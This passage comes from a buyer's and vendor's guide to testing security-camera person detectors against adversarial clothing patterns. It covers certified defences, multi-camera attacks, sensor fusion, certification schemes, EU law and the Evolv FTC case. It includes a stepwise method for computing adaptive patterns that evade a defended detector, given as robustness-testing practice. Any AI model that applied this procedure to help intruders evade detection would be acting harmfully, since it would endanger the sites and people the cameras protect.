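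The researchers certify a person in a test picture only if this check succeeds for every possible position of the patch. Certified recall is the share of objects that pass, and is shown here for a square patch that covers 1% of the picture.

| Position of the patch | VOC (20 kinds of object) | COCO (80 kinds of object) |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% | 28.8% |
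| On the object | 18.0% | 15.5% |

Only the last row applies to clothing. In ordinary pictures, the detector found 80% of the objects in VOC and 60% of those in COCO at the same settings. Ordinary accuracy dropped slightly, with average precision falling from 94.3% to 92.9% on VOC and from 70.3% to 69.3% on COCO.

A certified recall of 18% means that the proof covers 18% of the objects, but a real patch wouldn't necessarily hide the other 82%. In the ICCV comparison, ObjectSeeker reached an average precision of 69% for YOLOv3 under one strong attack, while NutNet, which offers no guarantee, reached 87%. Certification needs pictures in which someone has already marked the objects, so it can show a buyer how often the proof worked on a test set but can't guarantee that the camera will detect a particular intruder.

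### How clothing breaks the assumptions

The proof assumes a single patch that leaves enough of the person visible. A patterned shirt alone might meet this condition, but a patterned shirt, trousers and hat worn together don't, because any copy of the image that hides the whole pattern also hides nearly the whole person. Two burglars in patterned shirts also break the assumption, since a copy that hides both shirts may hide one burglar completely.

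Xiang and colleagues tried an extended version against two patches, each covering 0.5% of the picture. With the patches on the object, certified recall was 5.1%. They used only 200 pictures and a sample of the possible positions, so this figure is an estimate rather than a full guarantee.

The patch size is also misleading for a perimeter. In a 1920 by 1080 pixel picture, a 1% patch is a square with 144-pixel sides. It would completely cover a person at Axis's recommended minimum of 86 pixels, so no method could pass that test. A vendor should have the certification repeated with a patch that covers, for example, a third of each person. Even then, the horizontal lines would be about 35 pixels apart, so only two or three would cross a person of that size, leaving few ways to separate the patch from the rest of the person.

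A certified detection may also fail to raise an alarm. Under the proof, a person counts as detected if a box of the right class covers any part of him, even if the box fills the whole picture. A badly placed box can then put the person's feet outside the area that the alarm rule covers.

Running the detector on so many copies is slow. With only 10 lines in each direction and pictures 1,280 pixels in size, ObjectSeeker took 771 milliseconds per picture on one graphics processor and 117 on eight. Halving the picture size reduced the time on eight processors to 40 milliseconds, or 25 pictures a second. Twelve cameras at ten frames a second produce 120 pictures a second, which would require five such eight-processor servers. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some of the frames, or using the method on recorded video. A site that reviews its recordings every morning could check them cheaply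 this way, but it would detect a burglary too late to stop it.

### Checks over time

A pattern has to hide its wearer for the whole walk, while the system may need to detect them in only a few frames. Even Zhou and colleagues' outfit went undetected from start to finish in only 40% of real videos. The vendor can therefore accept weaker detections if they persist. For instance, the system could raise an alarm for one score above 0.8, or for ten scores above 0.4 within two seconds along a plausible path.

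This takes almost no computing time and helps against patterns that lower the score without removing the box. It fails if the pattern removes the box in every frame. It also lets through more false alarms, because a bush that scores 0.45 will probably do so in every frame until the light changes. The vendor has to repeat the false-alarm trial with the new rule.

Simple motion detection compares each frame with the usual background and reports any large change, without using a neural network. A patterned jacket changes about as many pixels as a plain one, so the pattern gives its wearer no obvious advantage. Animals, shadows and rain also trigger alarms, which is why many sites bought a neural network. Motion detection may still be worthwhile in a narrow strip between two fences, where few things should move.

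### Several cameras, one model

A second camera helps if it sees the person from a side without the pattern, but it helps less if both cameras use the same model. In *Fool the Hydra*, Tarchoun, Alam and colleagues (2023) attacked two systems that each combine seven views of a courtyard in a single network and report where people are standing. They pasted patches onto every person in all seven views and measured recall.

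| Patch | MVDet | MVDeTr |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 93.3% |
| Leuven patch | 82.6% | 92.9% |
| Natural-looking patch | 65.3% | 92.6% |
| Patch computed on MVDet with all seven views | 27.1% | 93.3% |

The first three rows are good evidence for using several views. Patches designed for a single camera did only moderate damage to MVDet and almost none to MVDeTr, which adds a transformer to combine the views. But when the researchers computed a patch on the complete MVDet system, it found only about a quarter of the people, even with all seven views.

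That patch had no effect on MVDeTr, so the researchers designed another attack that also misdirects the transformer's attention. It cut MVDeTr's recall by 46%, to about 50%. (The success rates of 73% and 62% in the paper's summary are falls in a score that also counts false detections, so they don't mean that this share of people disappeared.)

These tests show that seven views can fail together when one network interprets them all. They don't establish that a burglar could defeat seven cameras with a shirt, because they were digital and a real piece of cardboard can't face seven cameras at once. The second attack also placed one patch in each view instead of one on each person.

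If two cameras run detectors with the same weights, a shirt that fools one will probably fool the other when both see the same side of it. Using a detector with a different design and training data on one camera should help, although Zhou and colleagues' outfit also worked against four detectors that they hadn't used to compute it. The vendor has to measure how often the two detectors miss the same walk.

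### Sensors that don't use the camera's model

A thermal camera helps against printed shirts, but less against garments like Long and colleagues' heated T-shirt. Radar detects objects by reflected radio waves, and a fence sensor responds to vibration or cutting, so the colours on a jacket don't affect either.

Radar and fence sensors also have weaknesses. Buildings and parked vehicles can block radar, and a fence sensor won't detect someone who walks through an open gate. Both cost money to install and maintain, and wind or animals can set them off. None of the clothing studies described here tested these sensors, so the case for them rests on how they work rather than on measured results.

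To reduce false alarms, the software may forward a radar alarm only if the camera's detector also finds a person. A pattern that fools the detector then blocks the radar alarm too, which cancels the benefit of having radar. It is safer to send the guard the radar alarm with the live picture, whatever the detector reports. The two sensors should also have separate power and network connections, so that one cut cable doesn't disable both.

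### Hypothetical example: two sensors that each miss 10%

Suppose a site stages 1,000 attacked events, and the camera and the second sensor each miss 100 of them. If their failures are independent, the second sensor misses 10% of the 100 events the camera missed, so 10 events go undetected. If they always fail together, 100 events go undetected.

| Share of the camera's misses that the second sensor also misses | Events that both miss |
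|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 10 in 1,000, or 1% |
| 30% | 30 in 1,000, or 3% |
| 50% | 50 in 1,000, or 5% |
| 100% (always together) | 100 in 1,000, or 10% |

A vendor that multiplies the two 10% rates and advertises 1% is assuming that the first row applies. Two cameras with the same model may be closer to the last row. To support a claim of 1%, the tester needs about 300 independent walks without a joint miss.

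These figures apply if either sensor can raise the alarm alone. If both have to agree, the site misses every event that either of them misses, which is 19% of events when the failures are independent and 10% when they coincide. Letting either sensor raise the alarm causes more false alarms. Two sensors with 0.1 false alarms a day each will produce about 0.2 together, unless the same gust of wind sets off both.

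### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

An adaptive attack shows how long a defence will last once attackers have studied it, which most product tests don't. The ICCV researchers repeated part of their comparison with attackers who knew everything about each defence. PAD held up best, SAC failed easily, and NutNet weakened more than DIFFender, whose randomness makes an attack harder to compute.

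PAD's result may owe something to a weaker attack. The researchers couldn't calculate how each pixel of a patch affects PAD's response, so they only made the patch resemble its surroundings. Five of the other defences, including NutNet and DIFFender, faced the adaptive attacks that their own developers had proposed, and developers may not look for the strongest attack on their own work. A vendor should give the job to someone who gains nothing from the defence's success. That person can proceed as follows:

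1. Obtain the detector's weights and the defence's code, settings and thresholds.
2. Compute a pattern that lowers this loss: L = person's score after the defence + λ × defence's response to the pattern. The factor λ sets how much weight evading the defence gets.
3. If part of the defence prevents this calculation, replace that part with a similar function that allows it, or search by trial and error, as Niu and colleagues did with their tape.
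4. If the defence uses randomness, average the loss over many runs.
5. Start from several different random patterns and keep the one that works best on new pictures.
6. Print it and repeat the test walks with the usual controls.

The adaptive pattern should hide people from the defended system at least as well as an older pattern does. If it does worse, the attack is probably faulty, and the tester should correct it before concluding that the defence works.

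The report also has to show the defence's drawbacks. The following results for a covering method are invented. Each detection rate is based on 60 walks, and the false alarm figures are based on 168 camera-days.

| Measurement | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms in ordinary clothes | 59 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Alarms with a known pattern | 24 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| Alarms with an adaptive pattern | – | 30 of 60 |
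| False alarms per camera per day | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Typical delay before the alarm | 1.2 s | 1.9 s |

The defence raised detection of patterned clothing from 40% to 87%, but only to 50% against an attacker who knows about it. That second gain, of 10 percentage points, has a 95% interval of roughly −8 to 28, so the test doesn't show that the defence helps against such an attacker. False alarms also rose by half. The defence could still be worth having if most attackers will use downloaded patterns, but the buyer should know that this is the protection it is paying for, because a brochure could truthfully quote the 87% alone.

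### Matching the defence to the site

These suggestions are a starting point for a vendor's own tests. They are meant for cameras that already detect people in ordinary clothes well, because none of these defences can make up for a camera that is too far away.

| Site | Suggested defence | Main limit | Result to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small camera that runs its own detector | Adversarial training on varied recent patterns, plus a rule that accepts weak detections if they persist; a light filter such as PatchBlock if the processor has room | New patterns may still work, and all cameras of the model share the weakness | Alarms with a pattern computed on the final weights, and false alarms under the new rule |
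| Server with several cameras | The same training, plus a fast covering method retrained on clothing patterns; a second detector of another design on overlapping views; ObjectSeeker only for selected frames or recordings | Covering can hide ordinary people, and different detectors can share misses | Alarms under an adaptive attack, joint misses of the two detectors, and delay with every camera running |
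| High-security perimeter | Radar or a fence sensor that can raise an alarm alone, plus visible and thermal cameras with hardened detectors, and a guard who sees the live picture | Cost, more false alarms, and shared power, network or alarm rules | Events that all sensors miss together, in bad weather and with one connection cut |

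## Deciding whether to release, buy or update a system

Suppose a vendor tests its detector in March, retrains it in April and ships it in May. The March results apply only to the version from before the retraining. An evidence file keeps the vendor from mistaking them for tests of the new version, because it records the exact model, settings and cameras that produced each result. The vendor needs this file to decide whether to release the detector. A buyer can also ask to see it, with the adversarial patterns left out.

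### The evidence file

| Part | What it should contain | Gap to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Each attacker, with a test or a written reason for not testing | An attacker with neither |
| Versions | Hashes of the model file and training data, the confidence threshold, the alarm rule, camera models and firmware | "Latest version" instead of a number |
| Baseline | Alarms per walk in each condition, and false alarms per camera per day | One average for all conditions |
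| Attack tests | Alarms with each pattern, with plain clothes and with a random pattern | An attack success rate without a control |
| Poisoning checks | Provenance, label checks, comparison with the previous version and scan results | A backdoor scan and nothing else |
| Defences | Results with and without each defence, including an adaptive attack | Tests with old patterns only |
| Known failures | Every test the system failed, including earlier attempts | An empty page |
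| Operating limits | The smallest person in pixels, and the light, weather and temperatures the tests covered | Limits wider than the tests |
| Acceptance | The person who accepts the remaining risk, and the date of the next review | The name of a department |

The earlier attempts matter because a vendor can pass almost any test by repeating it often enough. A system that detects only 90% of people in adversarial clothing has about a 5% chance of raising an alarm on all 29 walks (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If the vendor is allowed to try three times and report only the best result, the chance rises to about 13%.

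The person who signs off on a system should have the authority to stop its release and should not be the tester or anyone whose bonus depends on the sale. The vendor and the buyer each need their own signatory, because the vendor accepts the risk of a weakness that thousands of sites may share, and the buyer accepts the risk of theft at one of those sites.

### Worked example: one page for the warehouse

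Suppose the vendor wants to install version 4.2 of its detector at the warehouse with twelve cameras, and the two sides have already agreed on the pass marks. If the system misses a mark, the result is conditional when a temporary measure covers the gap until a fixed date, and a fail when nothing covers it.

| Item | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| System | Detector 4.2 with its file hash, threshold 0.6, twelve cameras of one model | – |
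| Ordinary burglar | 59 of 59 night walks raised an alarm, and so did all twelve covered lenses within 30 seconds | Pass |
| False alarms | 10 in 168 camera-days, so the true rate is probably no more than 0.10 per camera per day; the agreed limit is 0.15 | Pass |
| Stolen login | No login worked and a second person heard of every change, but replayed video raised a fault after three minutes instead of one | Conditional: fix by 31 January, hourly patrols until then |
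| Adversarial clothing | Alarms on 29 of 29 walks in plain clothes, 28 of 29 with a random pattern and 24 of 29 with a pattern computed on the product | **Fail** |
| Poisoning | The model file matches the signed release and a scan raised no flag, but 4% of the training pictures have no named origin | Conditional: vendor traces or removes them by 31 March, second labelling check until then |
| Known failures | Version 4.1 failed the same clothing test | – |
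| Operating limits | People at least 86 pixels tall, site lighting on, no thick fog | – |
| Remaining risk | No signature yet | – |

This failure blocks the release, however good the other results are. The system missed five of 29 walks with the computed pattern, so the true miss rate for that pattern could be as high as 33%, at 95% confidence.

If all five misses happened along the stretch of fence beside the car park, the site could install a fence sensor there that raises an alarm on its own. The tester would then repeat the 29 walks in the same garment, this time climbing the fence. If every attempt raises an alarm, the result becomes a conditional pass rather than a full one, because the detector still has the weakness and a burglar could come through an open gate. The warehouse's head of security can decide whether to sign for that risk.

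Meeting the poisoning condition could also invalidate some of the other results. If the vendor removes the untraceable pictures and retrains the detector, its weights will change, and the passes for version 4.2 will no longer apply.

### What existing certificates cover

A vendor may offer a certificate instead of a file. Hurst warns that buyers still need to find out how a supplier trains its models, validates their output and controls updates. How much a certificate can replace depends on what the assessor tested.

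CAPSS (Cyber Assurance of Physical Security Systems) is a scheme that the NPSA developed with the NCSC. An independent laboratory checks a product's physical security, configuration, network security, authentication and monitoring, as well as how the manufacturer develops the product and fixes flaws. The result is a pass or a fail. According to NPSA's *CAPSS CSE Buyers Guide* (2025), the scheme "does not assure the operational functionality of the product", only the measures that protect it from cyber attack. None of the areas in the guide covers a detector's response to adversarial patterns. A CAPSS pass is therefore useful evidence that a product resists a thief with a stolen login, but not that it will detect intruders wearing patterned jackets.

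A catalogue entry for a video management system does not necessarily cover the cameras connected to it. After the system passes, the manufacturer may add functions and raise the version number, and the laboratory reviews the changes when the assurance comes up for renewal. Renewal is due every two years, with a full re-evaluation after six (NPSA, *Cyber Assurance of Physical Security Systems (CAPSS)*, 2024). The surveillance company Synectics gained the certificate for its Synergy platform in July 2026 (Salivio, *Synectics wins UK cyber security certification for Synergy*, 2026), but a buyer would still need separate evidence about any detector that runs with the platform.

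The NPSA tells sites to check a product's performance through a separate functional listing or, if there isn't one, to assess it themselves. A current listing may be hard to find for video analytics. According to BRE Group's *CPNI Video Analytics Scheme*, the NPSA has shut down its video analytics programme, the former i-LIDS scheme, and planned to consult on a replacement until April 2025.

The European standard EN 304 223 does address attacks on the model. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), to give its title, grew out of a voluntary UK code of practice. Its requirements use the word "shall" and its recommendations the word "should", and a buyer should know which is which:

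| Requirement ("shall") | Recommendation ("should") |
|---|---|
| Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks | Use independent security testers |
| Test every model before release | Share the test findings with the operator |
| Publish hashes of model components given to others | Be able to restore a known good state |
| Tell operators about threats the developer can't resolve | Treat a major update as a new model and test it again |

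A vendor could meet the requirements in the left column by having its own staff run the tests. The standard doesn't specify a test method, number of walks or pass mark, so two vendors could claim to meet it after very different tests. ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, covers how to assess conformity, and a buyer can ask for the completed assessment.

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of documents on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys methods for measuring robustness. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, which can prove that a network's output stays within certain bounds for every input in a defined range. They can help a tester choose a method, but neither sets a pass mark for a security camera. Formal proofs for images also tend to cover small changes to each pixel, whereas a patterned jacket replaces the pixels it covers. A vendor that cites ISO/IEC 24029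 should therefore state which changes its proof or test allowed.

### European law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the provider must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components or adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Article 15 gives no numbers, so the provider must justify what it considers appropriate.

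Many perimeter detectors probably don't count as high-risk. The Act lists the relevant uses in its Annex III, and Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) points out that not every AI system in a listed sector qualifies. Three of the listed areas matter most for security cameras:

- **Biometrics.** Software that identifies people at a distance by their faces is high-risk. Software that only confirms a person's claimed identity at a door is not, under this heading.
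- **Critical infrastructure.** The rule covers safety components in the running of road traffic, digital infrastructure and supplies such as water or electricity. A detector that guards a power station's fence isn't automatically such a component.
- **Employment.** Software that monitors and evaluates how staff work can be high-risk, even if the site bought it to catch burglars.

A vendor could move an ordinary person detector into the high-risk category with one update that adds face recognition. Police uses are listed separately.

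These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts. The December 2027 date will usually apply to security analytics that count as high-risk. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension, because the new dates are fixed.

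A high-risk system that is on the market before the Act's rules start to apply to it generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although a separate rule covers systems for public authorities. A private buyer who signs in autumn 2027 could therefore get a product that never has to meet Article 15, but can still write the same requirements into the contract.

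The postponement also gives standards bodies time to work out the details. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). The draft cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, covers adversarial examples and is meant to provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure works. It entered its enquiry stage in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. Until a standard is in place, a vendor that claims to comply with Article 15 is relying on its own interpretation of the article.

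The Cyber Resilience Act applies to a much wider range of products, including network cameras and their software, whether or not they use AI. Its main duties start on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to assess cybersecurity risks, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability has 24 hours to send the authorities a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification.

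The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. It is unsettled whether this covers a printed jacket that defeats a detector. A vendor should get legal advice before an incident, because 24 hours is too little time to get it afterwards.

### Claims without evidence: the Evolv case

Vendors in the United States also take a legal risk if they advertise more than they can support. Evolv Technologies sells walk-through weapon scanners called Evolv Express to schools, stadiums and hospitals. The scanners use low-frequency sensing rather than cameras, and the case had nothing to do with adversarial patterns. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, alleged that Evolv had misled customers by claiming that the scanners would:

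- detect all weapons
- ignore harmless items without anyone having to take them out of a pocket or bag
- detect weapons faster and more accurately than metal detectors
- reduce false alarms
- cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors

The complaint described a school where, in October 2022, the scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. After officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. A vendor can hide this trade-off by quoting a detection rate from one sensitivity setting and a false alarm rate from another.

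Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), took effect on 5 December 2024 and required no payment. It gave certain schools 60 days to cancel contracts from April 2022 to June 2023. Schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying could not cancel, presumably because they had seen the scanners at work. Schools also could not cancel if they bought 15 or more units, or if they added units more than 45 days after they first used the scanners.

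The order also bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms or test results unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The order binds only Evolv, but its standard is a sensible minimum for any vendor's brochure. A brochure that gave only the 87% from the invented defence test, without the 50% for an adaptive pattern, would probably not meet that standard.

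US policy has since become friendlier to AI companies. Mondaq's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* reports that in December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company with an AI writing tool. But the Rytr case was about what users might do with the tool, while the Evolv case was about Evolv's own claims. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* finds that the agency still pursues false statements about what AI products can do. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair, opposed the Rytr order but supported the one against Evolv, which the commissioners approved 5–0.

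### What an outside tester can add

Independent tests of security detectors rarely become public. *Assuring Computer Vision in the Security Industry* (Carruthers, 2023) is one of the few accounts. In it, Advai, a British company that sells AI testing, describes its work for an unnamed client in the security industry. The client's detector had to find various objects in busy, low-quality pictures and withstand manipulation. Advai looked for imbalances in the labelled training data, altered the pictures to see when recognition failed, and examined what an attacker could learn about the model.

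It found misleading labels, weak performance on some objects and situations outside the training data, and information that could help someone reverse engineer the model. It recommended more varied training data, labels for objects that belong to no class, a way for the system to recognise situations outside its scope, and better physical protection for the device that holds the model.

The scope of this work is a good model for a buyer's contract with a tester, because it covers the data and the hardware as well as the detector. The account is weak evidence that the product is safe, because it comes from the supplier, gives no figures, and leaves out whether the client fixed the problems or Advai tested again.

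Advai later tested five open-source detectors with sponsorship and oversight from the NCSC, again by its own account. *Uncovering the Vulnerabilities of Object Detection Models* (Carruthers, 2024) reports that the attack changed each pixel by only 1% of its range, or about 2.5 of 255 brightness levels. DETR was the most resilient and YOLOv5 the least. JPEG compression removed most of the attack's effect, and comparing the detector's output before and after compression could reveal manipulated pictures.

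A buyer shouldn't expect JPEG compression to protect a camera against a patterned shirt. Advai's attack changed the pictures digitally and relied on faint detail, which JPEG discards. A printed pattern is much coarser, and compression barely weakened Wei and colleagues' patch. Carruthers also warns that the defence may fail against attackers who don't need the model's gradients, the calculations that show how each pixel affects the score.

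A contract for independent testing should require trials in which people walk past the cameras with printed adversarial patterns, and a retest after repairs. The buyer should receive the full report, including the failures, even if the vendor pays for the testing.

### Ten questions for a vendor

*Introduction to NCST*, the NPSA's general guidance on networked security equipment, recommends finding out how a device connects to the network, what data it collects and where it sends them. The questions below cover the detector.

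| Question | Answer that should worry the buyer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. On how many test walks did an alarm reach a guard? | "Our accuracy is 99%." | Accuracy in single pictures doesn't show how many intruders raise an alarm |
| 2. Which version and settings did you test? | "The current ones." | An update may have changed them since |
| 3. How many people in ordinary clothes did it miss in the same test? | "We only tested the special clothing." | Without a control, nobody knows what the pattern did |
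| 4. Has anyone computed a pattern on your own weights? | "Nobody can, because our model is secret." | An attacker can buy the camera and experiment |
| 5. Who carried out the attack tests? | "Our developers, and the report is confidential." | They gain from a good result, and nobody can check it |
| 6. Where did your labels and pretrained weights come from? | "From a well-known public source." | A name without a file hash and a publisher isn't provenance |
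| 7. Do you train on customers' video or dismissed alarms? | "Yes, the system learns automatically." | A guard may dismiss an alarm about a real person |
| 8. Which attacks still work? | "None." | Every published defence has limits, so the tests were probably weak |
| 9. What exactly does your certificate cover? | "The whole product is certified." | Certificates cover particular functions and versions |
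| 10. Can we delay an update or go back to the old version? | "Updates install themselves overnight." | The site may wake up to an untested detector |

A worrying answer may only mean that the salesperson doesn't know, so the buyer should ask for a written answer from the engineers. If the vendor still can't answer questions 1 to 3, the buyer should run its own walks before signing, because these answers establish whether the system works at all.

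### Retesting after a change

ETSI recommends a new security test after every major update but doesn't define "major". For a detector, any change to the weights should count as major, since even a short training run can make it miss objects it used to detect in one kind of scene.

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New weights | Baseline and attack walks, with a pattern computed on the new weights; poisoning checks on any new data |
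| New confidence threshold or alarm rule | Replay of the recorded walks and of ordinary video with the new settings |
| New camera model, lens or image-processing firmware | Baseline and attack walks through the new camera |
| New site, or a camera that someone has moved | A blind-spot map, baseline walks, and attack walks where people pass closest |
| New published attack | Digital screening first, then walks if the pattern works |

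A threshold change takes the least work to test if the tester kept the original video, because nobody has to walk in front of the camera again. A new camera takes more work because the old recordings contain the old camera's image processing, so testers have to record the walks again.

After these tests, the vendor should release the update in stages. Suppose the current version produces 0.06 false alarms per camera per day, and the vendor first installs the new version on 20 cameras for a week. If the rate stays the same, there should be about 8 false alarms. If it rises to 0.09, there will be about 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 200 cameras, the figures are 84 and 126, and the vendor would almost certainly notice the increase, provided that a single cause, such as a storm or spiders on one camera, didn't produce most of the alarms.

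A trial like this provides almost no information about missed intruders, because real intruders are rare and a miss leaves no alarm to count. A drop in alarms could even mean that the new version is missing more of them. To measure misses, the vendor has to stage test walks at some of the first sites or compare the old and new versions on the same video.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version when an update goes wrong. The vendor should keep the old model file together with its threshold and alarm rule, because nobody has tested the old weights with the new settings. It should also practise the rollback on a few cameras. An earlier version may have a weakness that the update fixed, and an attacker could benefit from forcing cameras back to it, so cameras should install only signed versions that the vendor still considers safe. After a suspected poisoning, the vendor has to return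 to a version from before the suspect data or weights arrived, which may be several releases back.

### When someone reports a pattern

Sooner or later a researcher, a customer or a stranger with a viral video will claim that a pattern defeats the product. ETSI requires developers and operators to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and to have a tested incident plan. For a reported pattern, the plan could run as follows:

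1. Confirm receipt, and store the pattern as securely as the vendor's own.
2. Repeat the claimed attack with the reporter's camera, settings and distance, next to plain clothes and a random pattern.
3. If it works, find out which versions and camera models it affects, and whether it stops the alarm or only lowers a score.
4. Check whether anyone has used it in a real break-in, and whether that starts a legal reporting deadline.
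5. Tell affected customers what the weakness is and how to cover it, for example with a guard on the live picture or a second sensor. Leave out the pattern itself.
6. Train and test a fix, including against a new pattern computed on the repaired detector, and release it in stages.
7. Add the pattern to the permanent test set and correct the evidence file of every version it affects.

If the attack doesn't work in step 2, the vendor should ask the reporter for the original file and exact dimensions before dismissing the claim, since a poor print can make a working pattern fail. The vendor also shouldn't threaten the reporter with a lawsuit, because the next person to find a weakness might then post the pattern online without telling the vendor first.
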